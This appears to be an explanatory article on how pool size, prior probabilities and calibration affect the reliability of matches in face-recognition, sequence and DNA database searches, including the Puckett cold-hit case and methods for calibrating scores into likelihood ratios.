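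False match rates also vary with age. For the algorithm whose rate was meant to be 1 in 33,000, the rate was actually about 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35 and 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. If a pool contained 720 of those women, a search for another woman from the same group would produce about ten false matches. If it contained 720 of the Polish men, a search for another man from their group would produce an average of 0.045. These rates come from good frontal portraits, so poor image quality does not explain the difference.

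The National Academies report that these gaps are narrowing as algorithms improve, and NIST finds that some developers have addressed them. Specialists widely believe that false match rates for fingerprints and irises hardly depend on demographic group. For faces, NIST recommends choosing the threshold to suit the group with the highest false positive rate. That protects the people most at risk of a false match, but if the algorithm has large gaps, it means a much stricter threshold for everyone and more missed matches.

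### Twins, clustered errors and algorithms with flat rates

A strict threshold can't easily prevent false matches between relatives. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2022), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, tested face-comparison algorithms on photographs of twins, using thresholds that falsely matched 1 in 10,000 pairs of unrelated people of the same sex. Five leading algorithms falsely matched more than 99% of identical-twin pairs and between 78% and 85% of same-sex fraternal pairs. Algorithms that did better on ordinary mugshots did no better on twins. A threshold high enough to separate twins would also reject too many true matches to be useful.

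Identical twins are common enough to matter in a large pool. According to Grother, 0.7% of people in the US are an identical twin. Suppose a pool holds a tenth of the population, and the operator has chosen a threshold at which unrelated people cause false alarms in 0.1% of searches. If one twin in ten has their sibling in the pool, identical twins could cause false alarms in up to another 0.07% of searches. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms from unrelated people much faster than those from twins.

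Some apparent false matches are mistakes in the records. Grother lists twins, siblings and people enrolled under two identities as causes of high false-match scores in a database of 12 million mugshots. When someone is enrolled under two identities, the algorithm has found the right person but the test counts it as an error, so the measured false match rate is too high.

The binomial model also requires the comparisons to be independent, but all the comparisons in one search share the same query. A blurred photograph or a common type of face may resemble many candidates at once. Suppose one query in ten has a false match rate of 1 in 100,000 and the others never produce a false match. The average rate is still one in a million, so searching a pool of a million gives an average of one false match per search. But the false matches now occur in only a tenth of the searches, about ten at a time.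 The false positive identification rate is therefore 10%, instead of the 63% that the binomial model gives.

Repeated photographs have a similar effect. If a lookalike has five mugshots on file, all five may match the query, giving the police five false matches but only one wrong suspect. Dependence between comparisons doesn't change the expected number of false matches if f comes from the same mix of queries and candidates. It does change how those matches are spread across searches, so N × f estimates the number of false matches more reliably than the binomial formula estimates the share of searches with at least one.

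N × f is wrong for some algorithms. NIST found that a few keep the false positive identification rate roughly constant as the pool grows. Some developers adjust the scores according to the rest of the pool, and others use an index. NIST warns against using the binomial model for such systems and measures their error rates by running full searches. An operator can check which kind they have by searching for the same people, who are in neither pool, in a small pool and a much larger one. If the false positive rate hardly changes, they should also check whether the system misses more true matches in the larger pool.

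### BLAST's E-value

Biologists routinely use a number that accounts for the size of the search. The program BLAST searches databases of protein or DNA sequences for ones similar to a query. It aligns stretches of the query with stretches of the database sequences, scores each alignment, and reports an E-value with the score. The E-value is the number of alignments with an equal or higher score that we would expect by chance when searching that database. In an example from the Technical University of Denmark, an alignment scoring 110 has an E-value of 8.7, and one scoring 135 has an E-value of 0.0001.

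Karlin and Altschul (1990) worked out the formula:

E = K m n e^(−λS)

Here S is the alignment's score, m is the length of the query, and n is the total length of all the sequences in the database. K and λ are constants that depend on the scoring system. Since E is proportional to n, doubling the database's size doubles the E-value. An alignment with an E-value of 0.001 would have an E-value of 1 in a database a thousand times larger, even though the two sequences would be just as similar.

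The E-value corresponds to N × f in a face search, with f measured at the candidate's own score instead of at a fixed threshold. The probability of at least one chance hit scoring at least as high as the candidate is 1 − e^(−E), where E is the E-value. For an E-value of 1 this is 63%, the same as for a search of a million photographs with a false match rate of one in a million.

*The statistics of global sequence comparison* makes the same correction to P-values. A P-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as good. If an alignment has a P-value of 0.0001 in a single comparison, but a biologist picked it as the best of 1,000 independent alignments, its corrected P-value should be about 0.1.

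Because the formula is exponential, a modest increase in score can make up for a much larger database. In the Danish example, 25 extra points reduce the expected number of chance hits by a factor of 87,000. At that rate, about 15 points would offset a thousandfold increase in database size. The highest score expected by chance rises by about five points with every tenfold increase in database size, whereas with a bell curve the rise would get smaller each time.

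An E-value is only as reliable as its model of chance. NCBI's *The Statistics of Sequence Similarity Scores*, a guide from the US centre that maintains BLAST, notes that "chance" can have several meanings, including comparisons between real sequences with no common ancestor. Some unrelated proteins contain long repetitive stretches that align well with each other, which can produce misleadingly low E-values unless the program filters them out. Lookalikes cause a similar problem in face recognition.

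A face-search developer could report a similar number by multiplying the false match rate at a candidate's score by the size of the pool. This would estimate how many strangers would score at least as well as the candidate, not the probability that the candidate is the right person. In Grother's test on the photographs of John Lennon, the score from NEC's 2014 algorithm had a false match rate of 0.002, so a search of 12 million strangers would produce about 24,000 such matches. The score from Paravision's 2025 algorithm had a rate below 0.0000005, so the same search would produce fewer than six.

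## Working out the probability that a match is right

Suppose a search produces one false match on average, and this time it returns a single candidate. That candidate may be a false match, or the search may have found the right person and produced no false matches. To judge which is more likely, an analyst needs to know how often the right person is in the pool and how often the system finds them when they are.

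### The formula for a single candidate

The presence probability, q, is the probability before the search that the right answer is in the pool. The hit rate, h, is the probability that the right answer reaches the threshold if it is in the pool. As before, N is the size of the pool and f is the false match rate. The derivation assumes that every candidate was equally likely before the search to be the right one, with probability q/N, and that the comparisons are independent.

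A search that returns one candidate and no other has three possible explanations.

| Explanation | Probability before the search | Probability of this result |
|---|---|---|
| The candidate is right | q/N | h(1 − f)^(N−1) |
| Another candidate is right, but the system missed it | q(N − 1)/N | (1 − h) f (1 − f)^(N−2) |
| The right answer isn't in the pool | 1 − q | f (1 − f)^(N−1) |

Multiplying across a row gives the weight of that explanation, and Bayes' rule divides the first weight by the sum of all three. The powers of 1 − f practically cancel. If we multiply what remains by N, and treat N − 1 as N, the weights are qh, N f q(1 − h) and N f (1 − q). The last two add up to N f (1 − qh), so

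P(the match is right) ≈ qh / (qh + N f (1 − qh))

With q = 0.5, h = 0.9 and a false match rate of one in a million, a lone candidate from a pool of 1,000 has a 99.9% probability of being right. A lone candidate with the same score from a pool of one million has a probability of 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.55), or 45%.

The presence probability matters as much as the size of the pool. In this table, h stays at 0.9 and f stays at one in a million.

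| Presence probability | Pool of 1,000 | Pool of 100,000 | Pool of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 8% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 99% | 50% | 9% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 89% | 45% |
| 90% | 99.98% | 98% | 81% |

A developer can measure f and h in a laboratory, but q depends on what the customer searches for. An operator with good records can estimate q indirectly from the share of searches that return at least one candidate, which under the same assumptions is about 1 − (1 − qh)e^(−Nf). Say a police force searches 100,000 photographs at a false match rate of one in a million, and 37% of its searches return at least one candidate. Then qh is about 0.30, and a lone candidate is right about 81% of the time. If the false match rate on the force's own images is actually two in a million, the same 37% gives a qh of about 0.23, and a lone candidate is right about 60% of the time.

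### Several candidates and unequal priors

A more general formula covers searches that return several candidates, or candidates who were not equally likely to begin with. Slooten and Meester (2012), in *Forensic Identification: Database likelihood ratios and familial DNA searching*, derived it for police who search a DNA database for an offender's relatives. Write πᵢ for the prior probability that candidate i is the right one, π₀ for the probability that nobody in the pool is, and rᵢ for the likelihood ratio from comparing candidate i with the query. Then

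P(candidate i is right) = rᵢ πᵢ / (π₀ + Σₖ rₖ πₖ)

If all candidates in the pool have equal priors, this becomes the calculation that Ryu and colleagues built into contrastive training, which includes an extra term ν for "none". Here, ν = N(1 − q)/q.

In the search of a million candidates, the likelihood ratio is h/f, or 900,000, for a candidate who reaches the threshold and about 0.1 for one who falls short. If two candidates reach the threshold, each has a 31% probability of being right, and there is a 34% probability that the right person isn't in the pool. In the pool of 1,000, two such candidates would each have a probability of almost exactly 50%.

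### When comparisons are not independent

False matches that cluster on certain queries can make the formula badly wrong. In the earlier example, one query in ten caused all the false matches, although the average rate was still one in a million. In a pool of a million, such a query returns about ten wrong people and almost never just one. A lone candidate would therefore be right more than 99.9% of the time, instead of the 45% that the formula gives. Here the formula understates how often a lone candidate is right because it assumes independence, but an operator can't count on clustering always having this effect.

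Including the suspect's relatives in the calculation usually lowers the probability that the match is right. Suppose an unrelated man has a 1 in 1.1 million chance of matching a DNA profile and the suspect's brother has a 1 in 1,000 chance. If the brother is as likely to be the culprit as any other man, leaving him out affects the calculation as much as leaving out 1,100 strangers.

### The island problem

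The presence probability is easier to think about when the possible culprits form a closed group. Slooten and Meester (2012), in *Forensic identification: the Island Problem and its generalisations*, analyse a classic puzzle of this kind. One of the M inhabitants of an island has committed a crime, and we know that the culprit has some trait that each inhabitant has independently with probability f. The police test one inhabitant at random, who turns out to have the trait. If everyone was equally likely to be guilty beforehand,

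P(the suspect is the culprit) = 1 / (1 + f(M − 1))

The denominator is the expected number of people with the trait, counting the culprit and the chance matches among the other M − 1 inhabitants. *A Bayesian network approach to the database search problem in criminal proceedings* (Biedermann, Vuille and Taroni, 2012) uses a DNA profile that 1% of people share. On an island of 101 people, a suspect with that profile would have a 50% chance of being the culprit.

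Now suppose the police have a database of N islanders' profiles, search it and find exactly one match. The search has ruled out the other N − 1 people in the database, so only the M − N islanders outside it could still be the culprit. The probability becomes

P(the match is right) = 1 / (1 + f(M − N))

The single-candidate formula gives the same result if we set h = 1 and q = N/M, the share of possible culprits who are in the database. A lone match has a 67% chance of being the culprit if 51 of the 101 islanders are in the database, and is certain to be the culprit if all 101 are.

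These calculations treat f as known. Slooten and Meester show that if it is uncertain, with mean f and standard deviation σ, the analyst should replace it with f + σ²/f. The new value is higher because we know that the culprit has the trait, which is more likely if the trait is more common. With a million other islanders, a mean of one in a million and a standard deviation of 0.9 in a million, the probability that the suspect is the culprit falls from 50% to 36%.

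### The search that found John Puckett

In 1972 somebody raped and killed Diana Sylvester, a 22-year-old nurse in San Francisco. According to a news report republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, a 2004 search of California's offender database linked deteriorated DNA from the attacker's sperm to John Puckett, then 70, who had a history of rape. Forensic scientists call such a match a cold hit, because the search produces the suspect. Puckett said he was innocent and that the match was a coincidence.

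*False positives*, a post on the statistics blog Probably?, gives the figures. The database held 338,000 profiles, and only Puckett's matched. The prosecution's expert estimated that 1 in 1.1 million Caucasian men would match by chance. At a pretrial hearing, the defence's DNA expert, Bicka Barlow, argued for multiplying that probability by the size of the database, which gives about 0.31. The likelihood ratio would then be about 3.25 instead of 1.1 million.

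Barlow was following the National Research Council's *The Evaluation of Forensic DNA Evidence* (1996), its second report on DNA evidence. By the time of Puckett's trial, statisticians had been arguing over its recommendation for more than ten years.

### The case for multiplying by the size of the database

The Council's first report, in 1992, had proposed a stricter rule. The laboratory would use one set of DNA markers to search the database and test the suspect on a second set, and the jury would hear only about the second. The 1996 report found this hard to apply, because a small or damaged sample may not contain enough usable markers for both steps.

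It recommended multiplying the random-match probability by the number of people in the database, and supported this with an analogy. If we toss 20 supposedly fair coins and all of them land heads, which has about a one in a million chance, we have reason to doubt the coins. But if we repeat the experiment often enough, 20 heads will eventually turn up even with fair coins. A database search repeats an experiment in the same way, so a chance match becomes less surprising as the database grows.

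The statistician Anders Stockmarr derived the same number in a different way in 1999. *The DNA database search controversy revisited* (Storvik and Egeland, 2006) explains that Stockmarr objected to testing the hypothesis "this suspect is the source", since nobody would have thought of it before seeing the search result. He instead tested "the source is somewhere in the database", which investigators could have stated in advance. If everyone in the database is equally likely to be the source, a single match gives that hypothesis a likelihood ratio of 1/(N f).

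### The case against multiplying

In *Evaluating DNA Profile Evidence When the Suspect Is Identified Through a Database Search* (1996), Balding and Donnelly argue that when a search finds only one match, the evidence against that suspect is slightly stronger than if police had tested the suspect alone, because the search has also ruled out other people.

If the database held everyone on earth and only one person matched, that person must have left the stain, barring laboratory error. Yet multiplying the probability of a chance match by the size of the database would make the evidence almost worthless. The 1996 report accepts that a search of the whole population should give a definitive answer, and it tells analysts to take account of a database that covers a large part of the population. It gives no rule for moving from one treatment to the other.

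Balding and Donnelly also describe a suspect whom the police already have good reason to test, and who matches. A defence lawyer could then insist on a search of every available database. If nobody else matched, the lawyer could use the multiplication rule to argue that the case had become much weaker, even though the search had only ruled out other suspects.

*DNA Database Searches and the Legal Consumption of Scientific Evidence* (Donnelly and Friedman, 1999) answers the coin analogy with a different version. Somebody drops a coin known to be biased into a piggy bank. We take out a handful of coins and toss each one 20 times, and one lands heads every time while the others behave normally. The normal results make it slightly more likely that we have found the biased coin. This version is closer to a criminal case, where we know that somebody left the stain, than the Council's version, where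 there may be no biased coin.

Donnelly and Friedman accept the calculation of 1/(N f) but call it "the right answer to the wrong question". A court has to decide whether the defendant is guilty, not whether anyone in the database is. They also point out that 1/(N f) falls below 1 once the database is large enough. If one person in 100,000 has the profile and the database holds 200,000 people, the ratio is 0.5, and the only person who matched could present the match as evidence of innocence.

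Biedermann and colleagues say the prevalent and best-supported view is that a search tends to strengthen the case against the person who matches. They add that some professional bodies still recommend otherwise.

### How both sides get the same posterior

Meester and Sjerps (2003), in *The evidential value in the DNA database search controversy*, propose comparing posterior odds instead of likelihood ratios to avoid the conflict. The Puckett case shows why this works. Suppose that a million men could have left the DNA, including the 338,000 in the database, and that each was equally likely to have done so.

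| Hypothesis | Prior odds | Likelihood ratio | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source is somewhere in the database | 0.51 | 3.25 | 1.66 |
| Puckett is the source | 1 to 999,999 | 1.66 million | 1.66 |

The two hypotheses were very different before the search, but they are equivalent after it, because Puckett is the only person in the database who could have left the sample. Multiplying the Council's small likelihood ratio by the large prior odds of its hypothesis gives the same posterior odds as multiplying Balding and Donnelly's large ratio by the tiny prior odds of theirs. Those posterior odds are 1.66, a probability of 62%.

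The ratio of 1.66 million is about 50% larger than the 1.1 million for a one-to-one check, so the increase is "slight" only when the database covers a small share of the possible sources. The increase also depends on how many men could have left the sample, which a laboratory can't measure. Balding and Donnelly suggest that an expert could report the one-to-one ratio instead, which slightly favours the defendant.

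Storvik and Egeland reconcile the two sides by counting errors over many searches instead of starting from Bayes' rule. With the same figures, 1,000 searches like Puckett's would produce about 249 lone matches to the right man and 150 to a wrong one. The other 601 or so would return nobody, or more than one man. Wrong lone matches therefore occur in 15% of all searches but make up 38% of lone matches. They argue that the 38% is the relevant figure, because only searches that end in a lone match lead to a trial. It is also exactly the Bayesian probability that the match is wrong. The share of all searches that end in a wrong lone match is close to N × f when the match probability is small and the database covers little of the population, which is where the multiplication rule applies best.

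Agreement on the posterior doesn't settle what an expert should tell a jury. Donnelly and Friedman worry that jurors will apply whatever ratio they hear to the defendant. Jurors who start from a tiny prior for the defendant and multiply it by 3.25 will greatly undervalue the match.

### Weak profiles and second tests

The DNA Advisory Board's *Statistical and Population Genetics Issues Affecting the Evaluation of the Frequency* (2000), written for the FBI, applies the two approaches to a murder in which the only evidence is a cigarette butt. The DNA profile from the butt occurs in one person in 100,000, and a search of 100,000 profiles finds a single match. Balding and Donnelly's approach implies that the evidence is at least 100,000 times more likely if the suspect is the source than if the suspect is not. The Council's approach gives a likelihood ratio of 1, which means the match is unsurprising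 even if the suspect is not the source.

If a million people could have left the butt, the island formula gives a probability of 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%, that the suspect did. The evidence has raised that probability from one in a million to one in ten, but the suspect is still probably innocent. An investigator would be right to look into this person but would need more evidence to conclude that they are guilty.

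The Board then imagines testing five more markers. If an innocent suspect also has a 1 in 100,000 chance of matching on these, independent of the first set, a second match would raise the probability that the match is right from 10% to about 99.99%.

According to an archived training course for prosecutors from the National Institute of Justice, a research agency of the US Justice Department, police use a cold hit only as grounds for taking a fresh sample from the suspect, so the comparison that reaches court is one-to-one. This is a weaker argument for retesting. A fresh sample guards against a mix-up in the database, but if the laboratory tests only the same markers, the suspect will match again whether or not they left the DNA, so the second match doesn't help rule out coincidence.

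### When a larger pool makes a match more reliable

If a million people could be the source and the false match rate is one in a million, a lone match from a database of 1,000 of them has a 50% probability of being right. The probability rises to 67% with 500,000 people in the database and 91% with 900,000. The search can rule out each person added, and the probability that the source is in the database rises in proportion to the database's size.

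The probability that a match is right falls as the database grows if the presence probability stays the same. Suppose investigators list 1,000 people and are 50% sure that the culprit is among them. With h = 1, a lone match from that list has a 99.9% probability of being right. If they then add 999,000 people who have no connection with the crime, a lone match from the million records has only a 50% probability of being right.

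According to Slooten and Meester, doubling the size of a database makes its lone matches more reliable only if doing so more than doubles the odds that the culprit is in the database. If the probability that the culprit was in the original database was 50%, it has to rise above 67% for the larger one.

That condition applies when all the analyst knows is that somebody matched. An analyst who knows who matched can use that person's own prior. For a lone match with h = 1,

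posterior odds = πᵢ / (f(1 − q))

In the search of a million records, a match to one of the 1,000 listed people still has a 99.9% probability of being right, and a match to one of the other 999,000 is certainly wrong. Irrelevant candidates only weaken a match when the analyst can't or doesn't separate them from the relevant ones. A face-search operator could therefore make better use of a large pool by recording age, location and dates in custody, and using them to set the priors, than by giving every photograph the same prior.

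### What the Puckett jury heard

At Puckett's trial in 2008, the prosecutor told the jury that the chance of a coincidental match was 1 in 1.1 million. Prison Legal News' *Cold Case Hits Use Vastly Exaggerated DNA "Match" Statistics* reports that the judge ruled the alternative figure of about one in three inadmissible. The judge also kept the jury from learning which man the police had first suspected. The jury convicted Puckett, although there was no other physical evidence, according to Type Investigations' *DNA's Dirty Little Secret* (2010).

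The numbers in the dispute answer different questions.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How likely is one particular unrelated man to match by chance? | 1 in 1.1 million |
| If the source isn't in the database, how many chance matches should the search produce? | 0.31 |
| If the source isn't in the database, how likely is at least one chance match? | 26% |
| How likely is it that Puckett was the source, if one million men could have been? | 62% |
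| How likely is it if two million men could have been? | 40% |

The jury heard only the first answer. A juror who swapped the conditionals would have taken it to mean that Puckett was almost certainly the source. The excluded figure, 31%, could be misread in a similar way. Prison Legal News describes it as the odds of an innocent person receiving a hit, which a reader could easily take for the chance that Puckett was innocent. The calculation happens to put that chance nearby, at 38%, if a million men could have left the DNA. If ten million could have, the chance that Puckett was not the source would be 90%, but the excluded figure would still be 31%.

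The 62% and 40% figures are also rough, because they assume that everyone in the database was a possible source. A database of offenders compiled decades later must include many men who were children in 1972 or lived far away. If only 50,000 of the 338,000 could have been the source, the search ruled out fewer suspects, and the 62% drops to 54%.

The figures also leave out all the other evidence. *Probably?* notes that Puckett had earlier rape convictions and was in the area at the time of the murder. If a juror thought such facts made him ten times as likely to be the source as the average untested man, the posterior would rise to 94% with a million possible sources and 87% with two million. Evidence pointing to the earlier suspect would lower it. The DNA match made Puckett a serious suspect, but the verdict should have depended heavily on the other evidence.

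### Cold hits on average

Puckett's profile was unusually weak. In *Average Probability That a "Cold Hit" in a DNA Database Search Results*, Song, Patil and colleagues (2009) work out how often cold hits would be wrong across a hypothetical series of cases with no other evidence. If everyone in the population is equally likely to be the source, the average probability of blaming the wrong person is about (M − N)p, where p is the average probability that two people share a profile. This matches the island formula's error, averaged over profiles, when that error is small.

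The average probability that someone outside the database also has the profile is about 2(M − N)p, twice the average probability that the hit is wrong. About half the time, that person is the real source and the hit is wrong. Otherwise, the hit is right and the person shares the profile by coincidence. With 200 million people outside the database and an average match probability of one in a trillion, about 0.02% of cold hits would be wrong. For a partial profile, the analyst should use that profile's match probability instead of the average.

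US laboratories largely ignored both of the Council's proposals and went on reporting the random-match probability for cold hits, according to a 2010 conference abstract from the American Academy of Forensic Sciences (AAFS). In *People v. Nelson*, a murder case with match probabilities below one in a sextillion (a 1 followed by 21 zeros), the California Supreme Court allowed the prosecution to use the random-match probability without multiplying it by the size of the database. The choice hardly matters for such profiles, because one in a sextillion multiplied by a database of ten million is still only one in a hundred trillion.

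At that point a false match is much more likely to come from a laboratory mistake than from coincidence. *How the Probability of a False Positive Affects the Value of DNA Evidence* argues that analysts need the probabilities of both, especially when a suspect comes from a database search. But Donnelly and Friedman note that errors leading to a false match tend to be less likely after a database search than in many one-to-one cases, because laboratories profile the crime sample and the database sample at different times and often in different places.

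The formula can include these errors if f covers every way an innocent person could appear to match. Suppose laboratory mistakes cause one false match in every million comparisons. A lone match in a database of 338,000, with a million possible sources, would then have about a 60% probability of being right, even if only one person in a sextillion had the profile.

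## Recalibrating a score for the search in which it is used

The formula for a lone match uses only the fact that a candidate reached the threshold. The score holds more information, because a candidate far above the threshold is usually more likely to be a true match than one just over it. To use that information, a developer has to collect pairs whose true answer is known and measure how often the pairs at each score match.

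### Fitting a curve to known pairs

Cermak, Picek and colleagues (2024) needed this step for *WildFusion*, a system that recognises individual animals in photographs. It compares a picture of, say, a whale shark with every picture in a database. A neural network supplies the cosine similarity between embeddings, and other programs count the small details, such as spots, that two pictures share. A cosine of 0.7 can't be meaningfully averaged with a count of 140, so WildFusion converts each score into an estimated probability that the two pictures show the same animal, then averages the probabilities.

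One way to do the conversion is Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve. The developer records each known pair's score, s, and whether the pair matches, and then chooses the two numbers a and b that make the recorded answers as probable as possible under the formula

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a s + b)))

The number a sets how steep the curve is, and b shifts it sideways. With a = 20 and b = −12, a cosine of 0.6 becomes 50%, 0.7 becomes 88% and 0.8 becomes 98%.

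The other common method, isotonic regression, assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. The developer sorts the pairs from lowest score to highest and writes 1 for each match and 0 for each non-match. Wherever a higher number comes before a lower one, the method replaces both with their average, and it repeats this until the numbers never fall. *Calculation of Forensic Likelihood Ratios* (Morrison, 2015) gives an example with seven pairs, marked 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1. Averaging the fourth and fifth gives 0.5 each. That is lower than the 1 in third place, so the method averages all three to 0.67, which gives 0, 0, 0.67, 0.67, 0.67, 1, 1.

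The last two pairs now have a probability of 100% based on two examples, so isotonic regression can be badly overconfident at the ends of the scale. It also leaves candidates tied wherever its output is flat. WildFusion breaks these ties by drawing a smooth rising curve through the steps.

Across 17 sets of animal photographs, the combined system identified 84.0% of animals correctly, compared with 75.5% for the best single network. Isotonic regression did only slightly better than Platt scaling on average, but Platt scaling was 6.5 percentage points worse on nyalas, a kind of antelope, and 3 points better on a set of dolphins. Calibrating with only 10 labelled images from each set still gave 79.5% accuracy, and using more than 200 brought little further gain.

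These percentages show how often the top candidate was right when the animal was always in the database, but not whether 90% of the pairs that WildFusion rates at 90% are true matches.

### Relevance scores for documents

Zhuang, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran that kind of check on document search in *Beyond Ranking*. They tested Jev, a model released by TypeSafe in September 2026 that rates how relevant a document is to a query. TypeSafe says Jev returns calibrated probabilities. Zhuang and colleagues compared its output with human judgements of 2,786 query-passage pairs from a 2021 test collection. Only 66% of the pairs that Jev scored above 0.9 were relevant. Jev gave 1,006 pairs a probability of exactly 0 or 1, and was wrong about 158 of them.

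They then fitted a Platt curve to 2,257 pairs from a 2019 collection and applied it unchanged to the 2021 pairs. Jev's Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for relevant, 0 for not), fell from 0.213 to 0.147. The ranking stayed the same because a rising curve doesn't change the order of the scores.

The 2019 curve worked less well on four collections from other fields. It reduced Jev's most confident mistakes there, but the average Brier score worsened from 0.197 to 0.214. A curve may also suit only one wording of the question. Jev's uncorrected Brier score on the 2021 pairs ranged from 0.196 to 0.322, depending on how Zhuang and colleagues phrased the request for a relevance rating. After a separate Platt fit for each wording, every score was 0.156 or lower.

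*Post-Calibration Reliability Reranking of Relevance Decisions via Label-wise Monotone Projection* (2026) reports a larger improvement on a product-search dataset. Temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw outputs by one fitted number, cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.183 to 0.013, but the model's accuracy stayed at 57.1%.

*Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval* (2026) writes Jev's raw score as P(R = 1 | q, d), the notation for a probability of relevance, but states that it did not evaluate calibration.

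Zhuang and colleagues included only passages that an assessor had judged. Their curve therefore applies to that mix of passages, and relevant passages may be much rarer in the whole collection.

### When the mix of cases changes

Suppose a developer calibrates a face matcher on pairs, half of which match, and the matcher gives one pair a probability of 0.99. With that mix, 0.99 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 99. If a customer then runs the matcher on a search in which one pair in a million matches, it will still print 0.99 for such a pair, although the true probability of a match is about one in 10,000.

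The correction is simplest with the logarithms of the odds, or log-odds:

new log-odds = old log-odds + new prior log-odds − old prior log-odds

In natural logarithms, the old log-odds are 4.60, the new prior log-odds are −13.82 and the old prior log-odds are 0. Adding the new prior and subtracting the old one gives −9.22, which is again a probability of about one in 10,000. The customer has to know the training mix to make this correction. If only one training pair in five had matched, the same 0.99 would imply a likelihood ratio of 396, and the corrected probability would be about one in 2,500. These figures treat the pair on its own. In a full search, the analyst would put every candidate's likelihood ratio into the formula for several candidates.

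Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, derive an equivalent formula from Bayes' rule, which they describe as well known. Their own contribution is a way to estimate the new base rate from unlabelled cases. The method starts with the training base rate, corrects every output, takes the average of the corrected probabilities as its next estimate, and repeats until the estimate settles.

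They trained a neural network on equal numbers of two artificial classes and tested it on other mixes. When one class made up 10% of the test cases, the procedure estimated 14.7%, and using that estimate raised the network's accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%. The method is unlikely to work in a search where one pair in a million matches. If the average output were too high by one in 10,000, the estimated base rate would be about a hundred times too high.

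The log-odds correction assumes that only the mix of matching and non-matching pairs has changed, and that each kind of pair still produces the same distribution of scores as in training. Suppose the customer's images are so blurred that non-matching pairs get this particular score ten times as often as before, while matching pairs get it just as often as before. The likelihood ratio is then 9.9 instead of 99, and the correct probability of a match is about one in 100,000.

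Changing the prior can't fix that error, because the likelihood ratio itself is wrong. The developer needs labelled pairs from the new setting, or a model that allows for the change. *Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* proposes dividing each class into subclasses whose proportions can change. That could help with the blurred images if the training data contained some.

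### Reporting a likelihood ratio and leaving the prior out

A developer can also report only a likelihood ratio and leave the prior to the customer, as forensic experts leave it to the court. To get the logarithm of this ratio, the developer calibrates the score as before and subtracts the log-odds of the training prior from the calibrated log-odds.

Morrison's simulations, for example, used 3,000 scores from pairs with the same source and 148,500 from pairs with different sources, so the prior odds were 1 to 49.5. If half of the training pairs at some score have the same source, the posterior odds there are 1 to 1 and the likelihood ratio is 49.5, though someone who saw only the 50% might think the score was useless as evidence.

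*The distribution of calibrated likelihood-ratios in speaker recognition* (2013) notes that a likelihood ratio can be well calibrated for many uses at once, whereas a yes-or-no decision suits only one combination of base rates and penalties for errors. In its 2012 evaluation of speaker-recognition systems, NIST stopped asking for decisions and required likelihood ratios instead.

The usual measure of such systems is the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr, which the speech researchers Niko Brümmer and Johan du Preez proposed. It averages a penalty over test pairs whose true answer is known. In words, the formula in *Improved likelihood ratios for face recognition in surveillance video* is

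Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over matching pairs + average of log₂(1 + LR) over non-matching pairs]

The penalty for a likelihood ratio of 99 is 0.014 if the pair matches and 6.6 if it doesn't, so confident mistakes raise Cllr sharply. A system that always reports a likelihood ratio of 1, which favors neither a match nor a non-match, has a Cllr of exactly 1. A perfect system has a Cllr of 0, and a system with a Cllr above 1 is worse than one that always reports 1.

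*Gaussian Mixture Models of Between-Source Variation for Likelihood Ratio Computation* explains how to divide Cllr into a part for discrimination (how well the scores separate matches from non-matches) and a part for calibration. The analyst recalibrates the test scores with isotonic regression fitted to the true answers. The Cllr that remains is due to poor discrimination, and the amount removed by recalibration is due to poor calibration.

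Suppose a system reports a likelihood ratio of 99 for every matching pair and for a tenth of the non-matching pairs, and 1/99 for the rest. Its Cllr is 0.35. Matching pairs are only ten times as likely as non-matching ones to get the high result, so the system should have reported 10 instead of 99. It should have reported 0 instead of 1/99, because no matching pair gets the low result. These corrections reduce Cllr to 0.24, so poor calibration accounted for about 0.10 of the original 0.35.

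It is hard to say what counts as a good log likelihood ratio cost. *An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science* (van Lierop, Ramos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 136 publications on automated systems and found that use of the measure depends heavily on the field, and that DNA analysts don't use it at all.

Cllr is also a poor guide to very large searches, because it gives matching and non-matching pairs equal total weight. Suppose one non-matching pair in a million wrongly gets a likelihood ratio of a million. That adds only 0.00001 to Cllr, but a search of a million candidates would produce one such false match on average.

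### Similarity and typicality

Morrison describes a forensic likelihood ratio as the crime-scene measurement's similarity to the suspect divided by its typicality in the relevant population. A given degree of resemblance between two voice recordings is therefore stronger evidence of a common speaker when the voice is unusual than when it is ordinary.

Many scores measure only similarity. To find out how much this matters, Morrison simulated a population in which each source has a single measurable property, so that the true likelihood ratios could be calculated. The sources' average values follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 2. Repeated measurements of one source vary around its average with a standard deviation of 1.

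Suppose a suspect's average is 2. If the crime-scene value is 4, which is rare in this population, the true likelihood ratio is about 1.5. If it is 0, the most common value, the true ratio is about 0.3. Both values differ from the suspect's average by 2, so a score based only on the size of the difference gives them the same likelihood ratio, about 0.5.

Morrison tried several kinds of score and several ways of converting them to likelihood ratios. Each error below is the median, over 100 simulated samples, of the factor by which an estimate missed the true ratio.

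| Score | Conversion | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Difference only | Two bell curves | 1.6 |
| Similarity only | Smoothed histograms | 1.6 |
| Similarity and typicality | Isotonic regression | 1.2 |
| Similarity and typicality | Smoothed histograms | 1.2 |
| Similarity and typicality | Logistic regression | 1.3 |
| Similarity and typicality | Two bell curves, equal spread | 1.9 |
| Similarity and typicality | Two bell curves, separate spreads | 3.6 |

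Including typicality helped, but a poor conversion could more than cancel the benefit. Morrison suggests that logistic regression, the method behind Platt scaling, may be the best choice overall despite its slightly larger error, because isotonic regression can overfit the training examples.

Typicality also helped less as Morrison made the population more complicated without adding training data. With four properties per source and several clusters of values, the similarity-only score did slightly better, but its estimates were typically wrong by a factor of more than 5,000. Face embeddings often have hundreds of dimensions, so these simulations can't show how much typicality would help a face search.

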